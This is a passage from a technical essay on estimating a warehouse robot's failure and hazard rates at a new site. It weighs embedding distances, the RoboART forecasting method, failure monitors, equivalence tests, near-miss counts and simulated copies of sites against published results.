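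In one dimension, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so nothing else about the shapes of the distributions affects it. Suppose one coordinate tracks brightness. At site A, it is −1 in half the images and 1 in the other half, because half the aisles have windows. At site B, it varies smoothly around a mean of 0 with the same standard deviation. The Fréchet distance is 0, although the lighting is quite different.

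*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this problem. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are, usually 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are random images from A, and y and y′ are random images from B. If the average score is 0.6 for two images from A, 0.5 for two from B, and 0.4 for one from each, then MMD² is 0.3. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the windows would make it greater than zero.

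The last method trains a classifier to identify which site an image came from, then tests it on new images. The classifier is right about half the time if the two sites' images have the same distribution, and if it is always right, the distributions don't overlap. This test is too strict for comparing two warehouses, because the classifier can tell them apart by the colour of the racking or a scratch on one camera's lens.

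The measures also differ in how they treat rare conditions. Suppose B matches A exactly except that 1% of its images show a loading ramp, which A lacks. MMD between the sites is then exactly one hundredth of MMD between the ramp images and A's ordinary images:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)=0.01\times\mathrm{MMD}(A,\text{ramp})$$

The sites look almost identical by this measure, but the ramp could add a full percentage point to B's failure rate, as in the earlier example. Nearest-neighbour distance would pick out the individual ramp images, as long as the scores aren't averaged.

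An MMD value is also hard to interpret by itself. *VANE* (2026) measured how far the images in two sets of robot tests were from a robot's training images, and found distances of 0.330 and 0.262. It calculated uncertainty ranges by resampling whole runs instead of single frames, a sensible precaution because consecutive frames look alike. *VANE* cautions that MMD does not measure how the robot and objects move, or how hard a task becomes when each action changes what the robot sees next. *DAUPNet* (2026) tested software that outlines objects in images, and found that it performed worst on aerial images, at a distance of 0.38 from its training images, although images of skin lesions were further away, at 0.45.

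### General and policy embeddings

How similar two sites appear depends on which network produces the embeddings. A general vision model, trained on a wide range of photographs, responds to most visible differences between two buildings, including posters and paint. The robot's own policy also computes embeddings when it turns an image into an action, and its training favours features that help to choose the action. If wall colour never affected the right action in training, two warehouses with different coloured walls may be far apart in the general model's embedding and close together in the policy's.

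The policy's embedding therefore provides weights that fit this policy, which the checklist lacked. A general embedding gives the same distance between A and B for every robot, although one robot may cope with the move and another may not.

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the policy π0 on a series of simulated tasks, one after another, while it rehearsed the old ones. In familiar scenes, success on the earlier tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points on average. In scenes with changed lighting, camera position or layout, it fell by 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks, and often reached roughly zero after the policy learned one or two more tasks. The output of the policy's image-processing layers barely drifted during this training, and by almost the same amount for familiar and changed scenes. The layers that produce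 actions drifted most.

This training changed the failure rate, but a distance between scenes from a general vision model would have stayed the same, because neither the scenes nor that model changed. An owner who retrains a robot for one new warehouse therefore can't assume that an old comparison between two others still holds, even if the robot performs as well as ever at A.

However, the policy's embedding is seriously limited for comparing hazards because it can leave out things that the policy ought to use. Suppose a policy produces the same embedding for an empty aisle and for an aisle where a picker in dark clothes is crouching by the bottom shelf. The distance between the two images is zero, and the robot drives on in both, endangering the picker. A general vision model would probably separate the two images, so pairs that are far apart in its embedding but close together in the policy's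 are worth an engineer's review.

The result also depends on which layer of the policy supplies the embedding. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to decide which kind of extra training data would help a robot most, comparing the opening image of each test scene with the training images without running the robot. They tried two embeddings for π0 on three real tasks. The one based on the network's attention weights identified the most useful pair of factors in two of the tasks but put other pairs in the wrong order. The one based on the planned action was better at identifying the least useful pair.

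Choosing data this way worked about as well as choosing it from measured success rates. In simulation, the resulting policies did clearly better in two of six comparisons and worse in the other four, and the average success rate was almost the same. But the settings could matter a great deal. In one task, averaging over the five nearest training images instead of using only the nearest cut the final success rate from 73.5% to 41.7%, although the same change made little difference in most other cases.

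### RoboART

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) went further in *Predictive Red Teaming*, using embedding distances to forecast success rates. Their method, RoboART, estimates how often a policy will fail in conditions where nobody has run it, which is close to what the owner wants to know.

Two policies learned to grasp objects with a real robot arm from more than 3,000 demonstrations, recorded on a table with a pink mat under fixed lighting. One was a standard diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of movements from random noise. The other was a hybrid that could also choose a single target position and leave the route to a conventional planner. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 runs under ordinary conditions.

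RoboART first uses an image generator to alter ordinary opening images so that they show a changed condition, such as blue light or a person behind the table. The generator makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best or rejects all four. This produced 100 edited images per condition.

Each edited image o then gets an *anomaly score*, its distance from the training images in the policy's own embedding φ. In the simplest version, the score is the distance to the nearest training image:

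$$s(o)=\min_i\left\{1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right\}$$

In the experiments, Majumdar and colleagues averaged the distances to the five or ten nearest images.

The *anomaly rate* is the share of images whose score exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold turns distances into a forecast. The policy fails in 35% of ordinary runs, so the threshold is set where about 35% of held-out ordinary images exceed it. With 70 such images, for instance, the rule puts the threshold at the 47th-lowest score, leaving 23 images, or 33%, above it. RoboART then applies the same threshold to the edited images and predicts

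$$\text{success rate}\approx 1-\text{anomaly rate}$$

On ordinary images the two sides agree because the threshold makes them agree. Nothing requires the flagged images to be the ones from which the robot fails. Whether the equation still holds in changed conditions is an empirical question, so Majumdar and colleagues ran both policies at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, more than 500 runs in total. The conditions were:

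- red, green and blue lighting
- a red, green and blue table surface
- a black bin, a white bin, a laptop and a candle as distracting objects
- a person close to the table
- a different table height

RoboART predicted some effects that people would probably have guessed wrongly. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

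| Images used for the forecast | Measure | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, 100 per condition | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited, 100 per condition | Average error in success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real, about 20 per condition | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real, about 20 per condition | Average error in success rate | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the forecast orders all twelve conditions correctly and about 0 if the order is random. With twelve conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so the forecasts contain information, although 0.6 only just passes.

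Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly what chance would produce with 20 runs per condition. That is fair for the error of 0.10, since a success rate measured over 20 runs is off by up to 0.09 on average through chance alone. But chance doesn't fully explain errors of 0.19 to 0.21, even with some extra noise from the 30 runs used to set the threshold.

### The test on real images

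The lower half of the table is closer to a comparison of sites. There, Majumdar and colleagues scored real opening images from the runs in each changed condition instead of edited ones. The owner of A and B would likewise take real images at B and measure how far they are from A's. Editing an image requires knowing in advance what will change, whereas a photograph of B contains every visible difference, including those nobody thought of. Edits can also miss side effects, as when the edited lighting left the objects' shadows unchanged.

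Real images gave larger errors for both policies, perhaps partly because there were only about 20 per condition instead of 100. The result for the diffusion policy also depended on an adjusted threshold. The usual rule for setting the threshold flagged most images from the changed conditions. Majumdar and colleagues judged this too strict and reset the threshold as if the policy's ordinary success rate were 80% instead of 65%.

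An owner could not make that correction without results from runs at B, which the method is supposed to replace. If the method flagged most of B's images, the threshold might be too strict or the robot might usually fail at B, and only those results could show which.

The same goes for the other settings. With edited images, Majumdar and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the number of reference images. The rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy, and the results in the table are near the top of those ranges. The team used different settings for the two policies, and different ones again for the real images. Someone who already knows the outcomes can choose settings that work well, but at a new site the settings have to be chosen before the outcomes are known.

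The experiment also used only one arm in one laboratory and changed one thing at a time. Two warehouses differ in many ways at once, so the experiment did not test the comparison on pairs of sites.

A much simpler distance measure gives a similar but weaker result. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested a low-cost arm on ten placements of a ball. With policies trained on only 12 demonstrations, the two placements with the lowest success rates, 22% and 25%, were also the furthest from any ball position in the training data, at 60 and 38 millimetres. The placement with the highest success rate, 45%, was 9 millimetres away. Across all ten placements, the correlation between distance and success was −0.63, just short of statistical significance. The ball in the hardest placement was also partly out of the camera's view, which may explain the failures better than distance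 does.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failed runs

RoboART treats unfamiliar images as a stand-in for failures. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one, though, and how well the substitution works depends on how often each happens. If a share u of runs begins with an unfamiliar image, the failure rate is

$$f=u\,g+(1-u)\,h$$

where g is the failure rate in unfamiliar runs and h the rate in familiar ones. RoboART's forecast is f = u. That is exact if every unfamiliar run fails and every familiar run succeeds. Otherwise it can be right only when the two kinds of error cancel.

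Suppose that at site A the robot fails in 50% of unfamiliar runs and 27% of familiar ones, and that 35% of runs are unfamiliar. The overall failure rate is then also 35%, so the errors cancel and the method looks calibrated. At site B, 90% of runs are unfamiliar. The method forecasts a failure rate of 90%, but the true rate is 48%, even though g and h haven't changed.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured how often robots succeed in unfamiliar scenes or fail in familiar ones. They used five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots, such as folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar scenes by changing details such as the size of the blocks or the rope's starting position. They sorted the runs into four groups by whether the scene was familiar and whether the robot succeeded.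 A good warning signal has to separate successes in unfamiliar scenes from failures in familiar ones.

One method they tested, similar in approach to RoboART's score, measures the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs. Averaged over the tasks, it raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 61%, and in the chair task it was 50%, the same as guessing.

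Their own monitor, FIPER, combines two signals. It checks whether recent images are unfamiliar, and it has the policy generate many possible next movements to measure how scattered they are. With one type of threshold, an alarm that required both signals caught 91% of failures and stayed off in 65% of successes. An alarm triggered by either signal caught every failure but stayed off in only 5% of successes. So unfamiliarity is informative, but much more so when combined with signs that the policy is unsure what to do.

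*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also treats detecting failures and detecting unfamiliar input as different problems. It trains an embedding on runs labelled as successes or failures, pulling runs with the same outcome together and pushing runs with different outcomes apart, so that distance reflects failure by design. This is an attractive way to build a similarity measure for task failures, but it needs examples of failure, and A's 3,000 clean runs contain no hazardous failures.

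### Why images alone cannot settle the question

Two versions of warehouse B could produce identical camera images but have different failure rates. In one, the concrete has good grip. In the other, a clear film of soap makes the robot slide, and it hits a picker on one crossing in 400. Any method that uses only the images must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Better embeddings or more images would not fix this, because the images are the same in both versions.

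*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves for classifiers that, without further assumptions, we can't learn how inputs relate to correct answers at a new site from unlabelled data alone, even with enough data to estimate the distribution of inputs as precisely as we like. The proof doesn't rule out guarantees under assumptions that link the new site to the original one.

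The most common such assumption is *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs may change, but the chance of failure for any given input stays the same. For the warehouses, this is conditional exchangeability with the image as the condition. If q(x) is the chance of failure given image x, then the failure rates at A and B are averages of the same q over different mixes of images. This makes it possible to say exactly what a distance would prove:

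$$|r_B-r_A|\le\|q\|\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)$$

The factor ‖q‖ is larger when the chance of failure changes more sharply between similar images. Nobody knows its value for a real robot, but for the usual kernels it is at least the highest chance of failure on any image. So if the robot is certain to fail on even one image, ‖q‖ is at least 1, and an MMD of 0.262 guarantees at best that the two failure rates are within about 26 percentage points of each other.

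To guarantee that failure rates agree to within 1 in 1,000, MMD would have to be 0.001 or less. Measuring a value that small is impractical because the standard estimate is noisy. Even for two samples of n independent images from the same site, it is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 images. Reducing this noise to 0.001 would take about a million independent images from each site.

### Which measures predict best?

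A measure without a guarantee could still work in practice. The largest tests of this come from image classification, where anyone can check a forecast against known labels.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested most of the distances described above. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured how far other image sets were from it. They fitted a line relating distance to the loss of accuracy on sets with artificial changes such as blur and noise, then used the line to forecast accuracy on other sets.

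The distances did reasonably well on new kinds of artificial change. But Fréchet distance, MMD and the classifier that tells datasets apart all failed to give reliable forecasts on sets that differed naturally, such as sketches, paintings and video frames. The network's average confidence in its own answers gave better forecasts. The best predictor was the drop in average confidence between the old images and the new ones, which cut the forecast error by nearly half.

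The artificial changes in this test resemble image edits, and the natural ones resemble a change of building. A forecast for warehouse B could therefore fail in the same way if someone calibrated the distance on edited images of A, so calibration requires data from real sites.

Later work has found better measures, but none that is best overall. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that the best methods combine a network's confidence with how evenly its answers spread over the possible labels. *ALSA* (2025) compared several methods on new versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the average error of four of them, in percentage points of accuracy.

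| Method | CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected) | CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected) | CIFAR-10C (artificial corruptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence (DoC) | 4.7 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Confidence threshold (ATC) | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| ALSA-E | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| ALSA-G | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A different method performs best in each column. ATC works like RoboART but uses confidence instead of distance. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the known accuracy, then calculates the share of new images above the same threshold.

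In other comparisons, too, how well a method works depends on the setting. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) found that the best method depends on whether the inputs or the proportions of the classes have changed. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) studied how well networks adapt to new data after further training. Distances between datasets predicted this adaptation better when only the type of image changed than when the task changed too, and a measure that did best in one setting was among the weakest in another. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), average errors range from about 4 percentage points to more than 60, depending on the method and the data. An owner who picks a method from a published ranking can't tell which end of that range to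 expect at B.

For a safety decision, overestimating accuracy is the more serious error. *ODD* (2025), which describes a method for predicting a lower limit on accuracy, therefore also counts how often the true accuracy is at or above the prediction. The average size of the error doesn't show this, because a method that is 5 points too pessimistic at every site gets the same score as one that is 5 points too optimistic.

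### Putting the burden of proof on similarity

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) builds this asymmetry into a statistical test. Most tests that compare two sets of data start from the assumption that they are the same, so a small sample usually reveals no difference. The filter starts from the assumption that the classifier is worse on the new data by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" only if the evidence contradicts that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a lack of data can't by itself produce a favourable verdict.

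The filter computes twelve numbers from the classifier's output for each image, most of which describe the classifier's confidence. A simple model, trained on labelled images from the old site, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the classifier is right. The filter then compares the average probability at the two sites. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, it never returned "suitable" when accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points. It occasionally made mistakes when the drop was smaller.

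That record depends on the estimated probabilities being accurate at the new site too. Pouget and colleagues show that without this condition the filter cannot guarantee any limit on false approvals. They recommend checking it with a small set of labelled examples from the new site and adjusting the margin:

$$m'=m+\Delta_{\text{old}}-\Delta_{\text{new}}$$

Δ is a site's estimated accuracy minus its true accuracy. Suppose the margin is 3 points, and the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point at the old site and 4 at the new one. The adjusted margin is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the filter's estimates must show no drop in accuracy from the old site to the new one.

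A warehouse robot has no direct equivalent of a classifier's confidence, because it outputs movements instead of labels. The scatter of possible movements that FIPER measures is probably the nearest substitute. Labelled examples are also harder to get, because the "label" of a robot run is its outcome, which requires a run at B, whereas a person can label a photograph in seconds. Pouget and colleagues say their filter concerns average accuracy and isn't meant for safety-critical uses where single errors matter.

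### What cameras miss

Some differences between sites do not show up in images. Majumdar and colleagues note that RoboART cannot detect differences in an object's mass. Images also miss differences in floor grip, unless the film on the floor is shiny. Both mass and grip affected failures or stopping distances in the experiments and examples above.

Other differences show up only over time. Walking speed mattered a great deal in the simulated crowds described earlier, but RoboART uses the first image of each run, and a still image of a picker looks much the same whether the picker is strolling or walking briskly. Embeddings of short video clips could register speed, but they would still miss intent, such as when a picker has just remembered something on the opposite shelf and is about to turn round.

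Rebuilding the new site in simulation can account for some of this. For example, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that success rates in generated video correlated strongly with real ones when backgrounds and distracting objects changed.

### From errors of 0.2 to hazards of 1 in 1,000

RoboART's average error was between 0.10 and 0.21. When the task failure rate is 35%, an owner can still use a forecast this accurate to see that a robot will struggle at B. But the owner's bound on hazardous failures at A is 1 in 1,000, and an error of 0.1 is a hundred times that. The owner could not use such a forecast to distinguish a site with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 from one with a rate of 1 in 100.

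To flag only 1 in 1,000 ordinary images, the threshold rule needs at least 999 ordinary images to set its threshold. With only 999, the most unusual image sets the threshold, so a smudge on the lens in that image could determine the forecast for B.

A distance between two sites' sensor data doesn't show how much their failure rates differ until someone has compared such distances with known failure rates. An MMD of 0.33 depends on the network, the kernel and the kernel's width, and *DAUPNet* advises against comparing its values with those from other work. Zha and colleagues rescaled their similarity scores to match the average measured improvement before plotting the two together. A company with robots in twenty warehouses could calibrate distances for its own sites by running the pairwise test described earlier on task failures or emergency stops. The result would show how much failure rates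 have differed at a given distance, for that policy and those buildings. It would not cover hazardous failures, because twenty sites with no such failures on record would provide nothing to calibrate against.

Unlabelled images are more useful for the narrower job of estimating the mix of visible conditions at B, which the earlier worst-case calculation needed. A detector could sort images from B by their distance to A's, and an engineer could check the most unusual ones for conditions that A never had. The engineer can dismiss harmless differences such as new posters and investigate others such as a ramp, so false alarms take time but do not distort the estimate.

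Suppose someone records 3,000 crossings at B with a camera cart, and the engineer finds no new condition in any of them. If the crossings are independent, new conditions occur in at most 1 in 1,000 of B's crossings, at 95% confidence. Even if the robot failed every time, they would add at most 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. Adding this to the earlier bound of 1 in 200, which allowed for wet floors and crowds, gives a bound of about 1 in 167, with at least 90% confidence. The camera check covers only conditions that a camera can show and that the detector ranks high enough for the engineer to see, so the owner still needs to measure the floor's grip and find out who will be walking in the aisles.

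## Can trials at the new site settle the question?

The most direct way to learn how the robot behaves at warehouse B is to run it there, with someone standing by the emergency stop. A trial of a few days can reveal frequent failures, but it provides little evidence about rare ones, and even less evidence that B is like A.

### What a clean trial rules out

The table shows how many independent runs are needed to rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence if the robot fails zero, one or two times. The zero-failure numbers come from the earlier bound.

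| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 0.1% | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs | 6,294 runs |

Salako and Zhao stress how sensitive reliability claims are to failures. Here a single failure adds almost 60% to the number of runs.

It is also hard for a robot to get through the trial without a failure. If its failure rate is half the rate the trial is meant to rule out, it has only a 22% chance of doing so. Even if its failure rate is a tenth of the rate being ruled out, it fails at least once in about a quarter of trials. So one failure in 59 runs doesn't show that B is a bad site.

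An owner who sees a failure may want to keep testing until the results look better. Suppose the plan was 59 clean runs, but after one failure the owner extends the trial to 93 and accepts the robot if it doesn't fail again. A robot that fails 5% of the time then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets two opportunities to pass. An owner can validly stop early or continue, but only under a rule set before the runs begin. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents such a rule for comparing two success rates. It limits the chance of a false positive whatever the two true rates are.

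A short trial also adds little to an assessor's existing confidence. If an assessor is 80% confident that B's hazardous failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 runs, 300 clean runs raise the worst-case confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 80% to only 84%. Reaching 98% takes 3,000 clean runs.

### How many runs it takes to see a difference

To find out whether B is worse than A, the owner has to compare two measured rates, and both are noisy. With n runs at each site and true failure rates p_A and p_B, the difference between the measured rates has variance

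$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}$$

A test at the usual 5% level declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the true gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

To distinguish a 20% failure rate from 40%, the formula gives about 80 runs per site, which would take less than a day at 100 crossings a day. To distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, it gives about 23,500 runs per site, which would take nearly eight months.

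When failures are rare, detecting that one site's failure rate is double the other's takes about 24 failures at the safer site and 47 at the other, however low the rates are. If those failures are hazardous, the robot has to do something dangerous about 70 times before the owner has a good chance of detecting the difference.

### No significant difference

Most trials are much smaller than this, and they often show no significant difference between the two sites. That result is weak evidence that the sites are similar. If A's true failure rate is 20% and B's is 40%, a comparison with 20 runs at each site misses the difference about 70% of the time. Fewer runs would miss it even more often, so an owner who wants the sites to look alike has a reason to run the robot less.

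In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies do as well when they calculate each movement in one step as when they refine it over four to ten steps. On a real arm, a policy called XR-0 opened an oven door in 42 of 100 runs with each method. The 90% interval for the difference still ran from 9.6 percentage points worse to 9.6 points better.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, as the filter for image classifiers did in the previous section. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the tester concludes that the rates are equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption in both directions. This requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to fit inside the margin. If the interval lies entirely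 outside the margin, the rates differ by an amount that matters. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Sujit and colleagues set the equivalence margin at 3 percentage points. In simulation, where runs are easier to do, 23 of their 36 comparisons came out equivalent, six showed a clear difference and seven were inconclusive. On the real arm they did fewer runs, 400 per method for each of six policies, and reported intervals and a McNemar test, which checks for a difference between paired outcomes, instead of an equivalence test. None of the six intervals fits within the 3-point margin, not even the one for π0.5, whose success rates were 79.0% and 78.5%.

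Those two totals also conceal opposite results on individual tasks. π0.5 closed the oven in 87 of 100 runs with the slower method and 74 with the faster one, but it opened the oven in 63 runs with the slower method and 73 with the faster one. Over four tasks, the differences nearly cancelled. Two warehouses can likewise have equal overall failure rates even if B is worse on wet floors and better in crowds, and a change in the weather would then make the overall rates differ.

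Showing that two sites have similar failure rates takes many runs. If the robot fails on 20% of runs at both sites, it takes about 275 runs per site to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. An owner who only needs to show that site B's failure rate isn't more than 10 points higher than site A's can use a one-sided test, which takes about 200 runs per site. If hazardous failures occur in 1 in 1,000 runs at both sites, showing that B's rate exceeds A's by less than 1 in 1,000 takes about 12,000 runs per site.

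The margin must suit the kind of failure. A margin of three percentage points is sensible for a robot that drops a fifth of its totes, but it would treat hazard rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 as equivalent. The margin must also be fixed before the trial, because afterwards anyone can choose one slightly wider than the interval.

When neither site has had a failure, the test adds nothing to B's own record. After 3,000 clean runs at A and 300 at B, B's failure rate is at most 1 in 100 and A's could be zero, so B's could be higher by up to 1 in 100, the same limit B's runs give alone. A's longer record doesn't lower that limit, because clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of zero at A.

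### Getting more out of each run

Some trial designs need fewer runs. One aims the trial at the condition classes that limit the bound, starting with wet floors in the earlier example. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, describes a more general version in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A statistical model uses each test to estimate where behaviour becomes unsafe, and it selects new tests near that boundary. The tester then draws some runs from the risky region and the rest from ordinary operation.

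Such a trial contains too many failures by design, so each outcome needs a weight. If a run i falls in class c_i, and t(c) is the share of the trial's runs in class c, the estimate of B's failure rate is

$$\hat r_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_B(c_i)}{t(c_i)}\,x_i$$

where x_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and m_B(c) is the class's share of B's ordinary crossings. Suppose the robot fails on 2% of wet crossings and never on dry ones, and 10% of B's crossings are wet. A trial of 1,000 ordinary crossings would include about two failures. If half the trial follows B's ordinary mix and the other half is all wet, 55% of the runs are wet and about eleven fail. Each of those counts as 0.18 of a failure (10% divided by 55%), so the estimate is again 0.2%, but its standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.06 points.

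The ordinary half protects against a wrong guess about where the danger is. If the robot fails on a dry floor, the trial can still catch it, and no failure can count more than double. In DNV's two case studies, on a car's adaptive cruise control and a small drone, this approach gave tighter bounds than random testing. DNV adds that the result depends on whether the test set-up reflects the real system and whether the assumed mix of operating conditions is right.

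Running the same scripted scenes at both sites also helps. A hard scene tends to be hard everywhere, so comparing outcomes scene by scene removes much of the noise. In the light-box comparison by Huang and colleagues, the outcome differed between the original and the copy in 42 of 160 matched pairs. At that rate, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 200 scenes run at both sites, instead of about 390 runs per site with unrelated scenes. The owner should repeat the scenes at A in the same week, with the same software, because old logs may come from a slightly different robot. Sujit and colleagues also kept the operator from knowing which version was running. An operator who can see the building will know which site it is, but someone elsewhere can score the videos.

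A scripted scene in which a dummy slides out from behind a rack at 1.3 m/s tests the robot's brakes and B's floor, but the dummy doesn't behave like a temporary worker who has never seen a robot.

Trials can also record more than pass or fail. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies by a graded score of how well each run went. It applies the same method to one policy under changed conditions, and a second site is one such change. For a warehouse robot, the score might be the smallest distance to a person on each crossing. Suppose that distance averages 60 cm at A and 50 cm at B, with a standard deviation of 20 cm at both (these numbers are invented). Detecting the difference would take about 63 crossings per site. If the distances followed a bell curve exactly, the robot would touch someone on about 1 crossing in 740 at A and 1 in 160 at B, and detecting the difference in contact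 rates by counting contacts would take about 2,500 crossings per site. But those rates depend on the far tail of the curve, and 63 ordinary crossings don't show what the tail looks like.

### Stops and near misses

The traditional way to learn about accidents without having them is to count *precursors*, events that come before harm and happen more often. For a warehouse robot, these are protective stops, when a scanner detects something too close and cuts the motors, and near misses that staff report.

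Write s for the share of runs with a precursor, κ for the chance that a precursor ends in harm, and u for the share of runs in which harm comes without any precursor. The hazardous failure rate is then

$$r=s\,\kappa+u$$

Suppose A had 60 near misses in its 3,000 runs and none ended in harm. Then the near-miss rate s is 2%, and κ, the chance that a near miss ends in harm, is below about 5%. Multiplying them bounds the harm rate at about 1 in 1,000. A's 3,000 runs without harm already gave that bound, so counting near misses doesn't lower it at A.

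Counting near misses does reduce the number of runs needed to compare B with A. If near misses occur on 6% of crossings at B, about 370 runs at each site are enough to detect the difference, compared with about 7,800 for hazardous failures at rates of 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000. If κ is the same at both sites and u is negligible, B's hazardous failure rate is three times A's.

Both conditions can fail, and κ is at least as likely to change between sites as the failure rate. In the earlier soapy warehouse example, pickers step in front of the robot equally often at both sites, and the scanner cuts the motors every time, so the two logs of protective stops look identical. But the robot stops in time at A and slides into the picker at B, so κ is 0 at A and 1 at B.

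κ also depends on who is near the robot. Unlike a visitor looking at a phone, staff who have worked with the robot for months step aside when it gets close. The harm that comes without warning, u, is just as awkward, because if the scanner fails to detect someone crouching by a shelf, there is no protective stop to count.

Precursor counts may not be comparable between sites. A narrow warehouse can have many protective stops and little danger, and the number of near-miss reports depends on whether supervisors welcome them. An owner who wants to use precursors should therefore record what happened after each one, such as how far the robot travelled after the motors cut out and how much room was left. The owner can then measure part of κ at B with a few dozen staged stops, though not the part that depends on how people react.

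### Running both sites in simulation

Simulation appears to avoid the problem of having too few trials. The owner films both warehouses, software turns each film into a simulated copy, and the policy runs 100,000 times in each copy. If the simulated failure rates agree, the real ones may too.

The tools for this have improved quickly. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a single video. It estimates depth, cuts out each object, generates a 3D model of it and places the model in the scene, taking about five minutes per object. A camera can't measure mass or friction, so a model that can interpret images guesses both from each object's appearance. A clear film of soap would make an object more slippery without changing the guess. So far, the system handles only tabletop scenes.

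Ranawaka and colleagues compared five policies on seven tasks, with 25 runs per task for each policy they tested, and report an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates. They calculated each correlation across policies within a single task, so the average measures how well simulation predicts which policy is better on a given table. Three of the seven correlations use only three policies each, and three random pairs of numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

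A high correlation also doesn't mean that simulated and real success rates match. When stacking dishes, π0 succeeded in every real run but in only 34% of simulated ones. Averaged over policies, simulation understated the success rate by 47 percentage points on that task and overstated it by 8 on a table-clearing task.

Their results allow a rough check on scenes as well as policies, because all five policies attempted four of the tasks without further training. Each cell shows real success, then simulated success.

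| Policy | Cup in bowl | Marker in cup | Serve fruits | Clear table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 88%, 56% | 40%, 40% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 12% |
| π0.5 | 100%, 92% | 92%, 88% | 72%, 80% | 40%, 36% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 68%, 40% | 28%, 28% | 4%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92%, 92% | 88%, 88% | 40%, 32% | 8%, 28% |
| DreamZero | 100%, 92% | 88%, 80% | 8%, 12% | 16%, 28% |

Simulation ranks the four tasks correctly for every policy, but its estimates of the differences between them are less reliable. GR00T N1.7 did 32 points better at serving fruit than at clearing the table in real trials, but only 4 points better in simulation. The four tasks are also much easier to rank than one job in two similar warehouses, because policies nearly always complete some of them and nearly never complete others.

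In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five systems on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real low-cost arm. None of the systems had trained on real data from that set-up.

| System | Simulation | Real arm | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 points |
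| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 points |

Simulation overstated every success rate but kept the ranking exactly, though the bottom two places depend on a single real run. It also shows why rankings can survive when rates don't. If e is simulation's error, the simulated difference between two sites is

$$\text{simulated difference}=(r_B-r_A)+(e_B-e_A)$$

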